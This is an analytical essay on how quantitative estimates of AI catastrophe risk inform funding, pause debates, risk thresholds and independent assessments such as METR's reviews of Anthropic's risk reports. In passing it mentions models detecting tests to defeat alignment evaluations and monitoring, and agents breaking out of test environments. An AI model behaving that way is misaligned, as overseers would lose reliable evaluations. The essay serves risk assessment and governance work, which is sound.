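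By that standard, Dario Amodei's own risk estimate would justify a halt. The same MIRI paper quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. But he runs a company that builds frontier AI and rejects a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian rivals would carry on. He therefore disagrees with MIRI partly about what a 10 percent risk justifies and partly about what would happen if companies stopped.

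People can also disagree about a pause while discussing the same low risk. *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues for a pause even if the risk of ruin is only 5 percent. One reply objected to the timing, because if campaigners try and fail to stop a model that then proves harmless, the public may laugh at the idea of a pause when a dangerous model arrives. A different risk estimate wouldn't settle this objection, which is about the campaigners' credibility.

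MIRI's disagreement with Redwood Research is easier to locate in a model. A short halt could be enough if early AGI systems did most of the alignment research. That would require the systems to be aligned already, or people to get useful work out of misaligned ones. In its paper, MIRI considers both conditions unlikely. Redwood studies how to get useful work out of misaligned systems, so the two organizations could disagree about strategy even if they agreed on the risk of continuing on the current path.

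Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo are the best example of people whose different numbers match their different priorities. Greenblatt is more optimistic than Kokotajlo about what a careful company could do without a treaty, and he focuses more on companies. But their published estimates can't show whether Greenblatt works on company measures because he thinks they are effective or became more confident in them by working on them.

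A company's decision to stop also differs from a decision to support a treaty. Suppose the risk is 25 percent with Anthropic in the race, 27 percent if Anthropic leaves the race to less careful companies, and 5 percent under an enforced global halt. Someone with these estimates could campaign for the halt and work at Anthropic without contradiction. MIRI also thinks stopping alone would achieve little. It estimates that a pause by the United States might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

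Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, although he describes himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical there. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but he doesn't consider this decisive, because his own work there could be good either way. He agrees that restraining AI development is extremely important, but he doesn't want everyone concerned about safety to work only on that, since very long pauses may never happen and shorter ones help mainly if safety research advances during them.

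His choice of work also doesn't follow directly from a breakdown of the risk. He took a job helping to write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He acknowledges the argument that most of the existential risk from misalignment comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, so improving the text would do little. He chose the job anyway, partly because some danger remains even with obedient systems and partly because the work suits his background in philosophy. Two people with identical risk estimates could sensibly choose different work just because their backgrounds differ.

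### Did the models come before the decisions?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made one of the most serious attempts to connect research on AI risk to funding decisions. Carlsmith joined its Worldview Investigations team in early 2019 and later led it. The team's task was to examine and document "key beliefs driving the organization's cause prioritization". This wording implies that the beliefs were already guiding decisions when the team began examining them.

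Research that starts this way can still change a decision. The team wanted a thoughtful outsider with no trust in the foundation's staff to be able to follow the reasoning and point out mistakes, as with the detailed cost-effectiveness analyses that the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes. Carlsmith also remembers "a direct path from research to concrete impact". But there is no public evidence that the foundation changed its AI budget because his estimate rose from 5 to more than 10 percent, or because the superforecasters put the risk at 1 percent.

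Open Philanthropy has given other reasons for what it funds. It attributes the limits of its work on AI and biological threats to a shortage of money, staff and knowledge, and to its comparative advantages. It also warns that people can't tell from a rejection why it turned an application down, so outsiders can't easily work out its beliefs from its grants. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* links the spending of its main funder, Good Ventures, to the founders' wish to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, which would be a reason to spend a certain amount each year whether the risk from AI were 5 percent or 50 percent.

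Timelines have had a clearer effect on how the foundation organizes its work. One of the leaders of Coefficient Giving's AI fund, which has made more than 480 grants, is in charge of "Short Timelines Special Projects". It is unclear from the title whether a model or a general impression of AI progress led to this arrangement.

In global health, by contrast, the foundation has described how a number affected its grants. A wiki page titled *Open Philanthropy* quotes the foundation's explanation of a change in funding for GiveWell's recommended charities. In July 2022 the foundation required a grant to do roughly 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good as its benchmark, and it later raised this bar to slightly over 2,000. Since it values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the new bar meant paying at most about $50 to save a year, down from about $87. There seems to be no public case of a large funder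 moving money between technical AI research, governance and pause campaigns because a risk model's result had changed.

The Future Fund's 2022 essay contest came close to testing whether a new estimate would change a funder's grants. But the fund's staff resigned that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the fund lost its money.

The campaigning organizations seem to use the numbers mainly to persuade others. The MIRI paper starts from the view that developers are not on track to solve alignment, and says that it won't fully defend this claim. It takes the 10 percent figure from other people's estimates and includes it for readers who are less pessimistic than MIRI. The AI Futures Project builds its own detailed models, but it has continued to recommend slowing AI development while its forecasts have moved in both directions.

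The fund that Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026 is an exception, because it uses a numerical model to guide how it divides donors' money. But it uses the model to choose among causes, not between a pause campaign and technical research.

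## Do the models help or distort prioritization?

Explicit models make mistakes and disagreements easier to find, but they can also make guesses look like measurements. How much harm that does depends on what people use the numbers for. A foundation comparing two grants can tolerate large errors if they affect both grants equally, but even a small error could change the decision of a regulator who would stop a company at an estimated risk of 1.1 percent but not at 0.9 percent.

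### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who feared an AI catastrophe to show their models. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have published many, so critics can examine the assumptions and compare the results with data. Cowen could find no such model of existential risk from AI.

Carlsmith's six-premise argument was already two years old by then. Martin and colleagues published their interactive version later in 2023, and Jones's model of growth and extinction appeared in a journal in 2024. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten objected to a different part of Cowen's reasoning. He thought Cowen had claimed that nobody can predict the effects of AI and then concluded that people should go ahead, although ignorance is no evidence of safety.

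The published models meet about half of Cowen's demand. Anyone can inspect their assumptions, but only a few parts, such as how fast AI systems improve at software tasks, can be tested against data. Jones chose the extinction risk in his model, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to another group's guesses.

Inspecting the models has still been worthwhile. Titotal found serious faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model because its code was public, and Houlden corrected his own table of optimal pauses. Jones's safety budget counts ten years of benefits against one year of costs. Readers can discover this only from the equations, and they could not have found it if Jones had simply written that the country should spend much more on safety.

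Numbers also prevent people from seeming to agree when they don't. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the others what odds they had had in mind. They had all approved the same sentence, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

### Does decomposition improve forecasts?

The experimental evidence is mixed. In 1994 the psychologist Donald MacGregor and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong published experiments in which 280 people made more than 1,000 estimates of ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying simpler parts. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse.

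AI risk is uncertain enough to be the kind of quantity that people estimate better by splitting it up, but the evidence is indirect. MacGregor and Armstrong tested quantities whose true values they knew, and splitting up a quantity helps most when people know more about its parts than about the whole. Someone with no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe may have no better idea whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a takeover. The probability of each premise in Carlsmith's chain also has to be conditional on the earlier premises, which adds a source of error that simply multiplying quantities avoids.

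An older experiment shows that people underestimate causes left off a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people got a version without several of the main causes. They should have moved all the probability of those causes to the category "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

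Readers of a chain of premises probably make this mistake too, giving too little weight to catastrophes outside the chain. A long list of routes to catastrophe can lead readers to give catastrophe too much weight. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people give a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

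A forecaster can partly guard against both effects by estimating the total probability directly before assigning probabilities to the premises. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a direct estimate of 65 percent, but his probabilities for the premises multiplied to 44 percent. A gap like this gives the forecaster a reason to look for a missing route or a badly judged premise, though it doesn't show which figure is better.

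### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. Forecasters can get a probability from the frequency of similar events, as insurers do for car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI and no tested theory of it, so forecasters can only use their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging very rare events.

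For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. Even if the true risk was 1 percent each time, there was a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no disasters, so the record does little to show whether the risk was really 1 percent or one in a million. It would take about 300 such forecasts without a disaster to count strongly against the forecaster.

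Alexander had defended this kind of probability a few months earlier. He sees it as a convenient way to state a judgement, whatever the amount of evidence behind it. A person can give heads a 50 percent chance both for a fair coin and for a coin bent in a direction they don't know. Some forecasters also consistently predict one-off events such as elections better than others, although no frequency exists for those events either.

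Alexander's defence shows that it makes sense to give AI extinction a probability, but not that anyone's estimate is accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions answered so far did not show whose long-term estimates to trust. But a government that ignores every estimate still has to choose between acting and waiting, and waiting is sensible only if the risk is low, hard to reduce or likely to become clearer in time.

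Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible. A model can help find policies that are at least worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. For example, at Jones's value of $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A policy that costs the United States $100 billion and removes a tenth of the extinction risk is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.03 percent. The tournament's median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38 percent and its median AI expert put it at 3 percent, so both should support the policy.

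If the policy removes only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even point rises to 2.9 percent, so the superforecaster should oppose the policy and the expert should only just support it. Better evidence about the policy's effects could therefore do more to settle the dispute than another survey about the probability of doom.

### Thorstad's objection

Some calculations multiply a small reduction in risk by an enormous number of future lives. David Thorstad, whose review of Carlsmith's report gave the lowest estimate, argues that these calculations greatly overstate the value of the reduction. If every century is dangerous, humanity probably won't survive long enough for most of those lives to exist.

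In a simple version of his argument, each century that humanity survives has value v, and each carries an extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If people lower this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the expected value rises by fv, to v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) therefore adds only v, the value of one century of human life, however large the risk was.

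A person who thinks the world is very dangerous should then value a given reduction in risk less. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.01v if the risk is 1 percent every century, but only 0.0005v if it is 20 percent. If humanity instead faced no risk after this century and lasted 10,000 centuries, the same cut would be worth about v, 2,000 times as much as in the 20 percent case.

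The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and that later centuries will be much safer. People who work on AI can argue that this is because an aligned superintelligence might prevent later wars, pandemics and attempts to build dangerous AI. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. It would have to become very low, because even a steady risk of 1 percent a century gives an expected future of only about 100 centuries.

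Thorstad's objection weakens models that get nearly all their value from the distant future, such as the one Rethink Priorities built in 2023, but has little effect on calculations that count only people now alive. At Sempere's median price, $27 million of safety research reduces risk by one basis point, which saves 800,000 people now alive in expectation, at about $34 each. The objection also rarely affects the choice between a research grant and a pause campaign, because both aim to prevent the same catastrophe and lose value in the same proportion.

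### Anchors and omissions

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. This effect is called *anchoring*. If an obviously irrelevant number can shift people's estimates this much, an expert's published estimate may well do so too.

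Carlsmith's reviewers had read his credences before giving their own. The AI Futures Project's illustrative takeover risks affect the results of a series of Gan's papers.

How a question is asked can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction from AI, people who answered in percentages gave a median of a few percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some very rare events, and their median was below one in a million.

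Researchers can limit how much people's estimates influence each other by collecting them all before sharing any, as Good Judgment did with its superforecasters in 2022. Keeping the numbers secret wouldn't solve the problem, since a word like "low" can influence people too. Researchers can also ask the question in two formats. If the answers differ by a factor of thousands, the respondents probably don't have a settled belief.

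Models also tend to leave out what is hard to quantify. Carlsmith's chain and Gan's simulations cover AI takeover but not the danger that a government or company uses obedient AI systems to seize power. Suppose that putting all advanced AI under one authority lowers the risk of AI takeover from 40 to 30 percent but raises the risk of a permanent human dictatorship from 5 to 20 percent. A model of takeover alone would show a benefit of 10 percentage points. But if the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the policy is harmful overall, because it raises their combined probability from 45 to 50 percent.

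A modeller can reply that essays leave things out too, and that a missing branch is easier to see in a diagram, but in the car experiment even mechanics didn't notice how much was missing. Leaving the risk of dictatorship out of a model has the same effect as setting it to zero, so even a very rough estimate would be better. Lifland's table includes something like this estimate, because it gives the chance of a great future separately from the chance of avoiding a takeover.

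Someone who wants a particular conclusion can also reach it using only numbers that look reasonable. Lowering each of Carlsmith's six credences by a sixth, for example from 65 to 54 percent, cuts his total by two thirds, from 5.1 to 1.7 percent. The modeller may not notice the bias, because each small change seems sensible. Critics can expose the bias by entering their own inputs. Modellers can help by committing to their inputs before seeing the result and by asking people who expect a different answer to supply some of them.

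### Risk thresholds

Anchoring, omissions and biased inputs matter most when a government makes an estimate binding. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use *risk thresholds*, which are limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable. US aviation, for example, has a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. If a nuclear plant exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, Britain's nuclear regulator considers that risk unacceptable. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

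AI companies and governments have mostly used other limits. The European Union's AI Act has a *compute threshold*, which places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Several companies have adopted *capability thresholds*, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute, and easier to assess than risk.

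Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds. For example, suppose a regulator will accept a 0.01 percent chance per year that a model enables someone to build a biological weapon. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year would try, and that a model above a certain capability level would give each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The risk is then about 0.2 percent a year, so safeguards have to stop 95 percent of the attempts. The regulator can then bar companies from releasing a model above that level unless its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts in tests. Inspectors test the model and its safeguards, without having to estimate the risk again for every release.

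Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is tolerable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to decide how much risk the benefits of AI justify, how much safety measures may cost and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make these choices. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they want thresholds to inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

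### A panel of assessors

The AI Futures Project's preferred cap on risk would go further by making the estimates binding. Several outside organizations would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each would estimate in advance the risk from the company's operations over a specific period, because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe after it happens. The government would then average the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

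The method of averaging could easily determine whether a company may continue. Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate a monthly risk of 0.1, 0.5 and 6 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. The mean is 2.2 percent, so the company is over the limit, although two of the three assessors put it well under. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with one who estimated 0.9 percent, the mean would fall to 0.5 percent. Carlsmith's reviewers differed by much more than these assessors do, so companies would have a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

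The group's example of 1 percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

The aircraft standard is also easier to check. Engineers can't test a design for a billion hours, so they use decomposition too. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can test each system and look for faults that would disable both. AI safeguards are harder to treat as independent. For example, a model that can detect when it is being tested might defeat both the tests of its alignment and the monitoring meant to catch what those tests miss.

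The AI Futures Project admits several other weaknesses. A monthly limit may give companies too little reason to do safety research whose benefits take years to appear. It is hard to make assessors account for indirect effects, such as the chance that a rival steals or copies a model. A malicious government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse, because violations are more clear-cut.

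Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. The death of more than a billion people would be unmistakable, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to define. Two assessors could expect the same events and report different risk estimates because they chose different signs.

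### What assessors can do now

Most published assessments of frontier companies reach qualitative conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from two of its models was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's risk report has no quantitative estimates, which the Project's own proposal would require.

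Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure as Carlsmith's chain, but it states its main claims in words, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Unless a company ties such words to numbers, readers can interpret them very differently. Someone who takes them to mean 1 and 70 percent gets a 0.3 percent chance of a misaligned model whose harm nobody would mitigate. Someone who takes them to mean 5 and 55 percent gets about 2.3 percent, more than seven times as much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but readers can't tell from those words how large the increase was.

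Individual employees are more willing to give numbers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger was referring to the next ten years and considers current risks low. A 10 percent risk over ten years is compatible with low current risk, because even if the risk were spread evenly, it would be only about 0.09 percent a month.

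METR's reviews show how weak the evidence behind a reassuring verdict can be. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

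In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded similarly to the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and covered a single document. Anthropic could veto its publication, but removed nothing.

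The reviewers also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which matters a great deal for a binding limit. Suppose an assessor calls the risk low in 95 percent of cases where it is low, but also in 70 percent of cases where it is high. Someone who initially sees a 20 percent chance that the risk is high should lower that only to about 16 percent after the assessor calls it low.

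Giving assessors more access helps, but the public may not see the evidence they saw. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's wish to keep the information from competitors is legitimate, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

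Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve this trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditing standards would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation at any time. These are good reasons not to let a company choose its own assessor, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it isn't simply approving the company's claims.

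Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science is too immature for auditing in the usual sense. Companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A sudden acceleration of AI research also makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Cotra therefore wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the assessor.

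### Which uses hold up

A model is more reliable for comparing options than for predicting the total risk, because some errors affect every option alike. In the earlier comparison of a pause campaign with a research programme, the full-speed risk didn't affect the ranking but safety productivity did, so a funder still has to test the inputs that affect the options differently.

Small differences between separate cost-effectiveness estimates deserve much less weight. Suppose the estimates for two projects each have a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and their errors are independent. If one project looks twice as good as the other, it is better only about 64 percent of the time. If it looks ten times as good, that rises to about 88 percent. Following the ranking beats chance in both cases, but a twofold advantage is too weak to justify giving one project the whole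 budget.

Break-even calculations can also remain useful under a lot of uncertainty, as long as most plausible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point. Using a risk estimate to help choose a capability threshold is reasonable too, because tests can later show whether a model has the capability and whether the safeguards work. A headline probability of doom is useful mainly for communicating what someone believes.

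A binding monthly limit on existential risk is currently the use with the least support. Assessors would have to distinguish a risk slightly below the limit from one slightly above it, but they can't yet be confident that they would notice even a high risk. They could first make forecasts that can be scored soon and often, such as how many times a company's agents will break out of a test environment in the next three months. A bad record would be a strong reason to keep an assessor off the panel, although accurate forecasts of these events wouldn't prove that someone can judge the risk of extinction.
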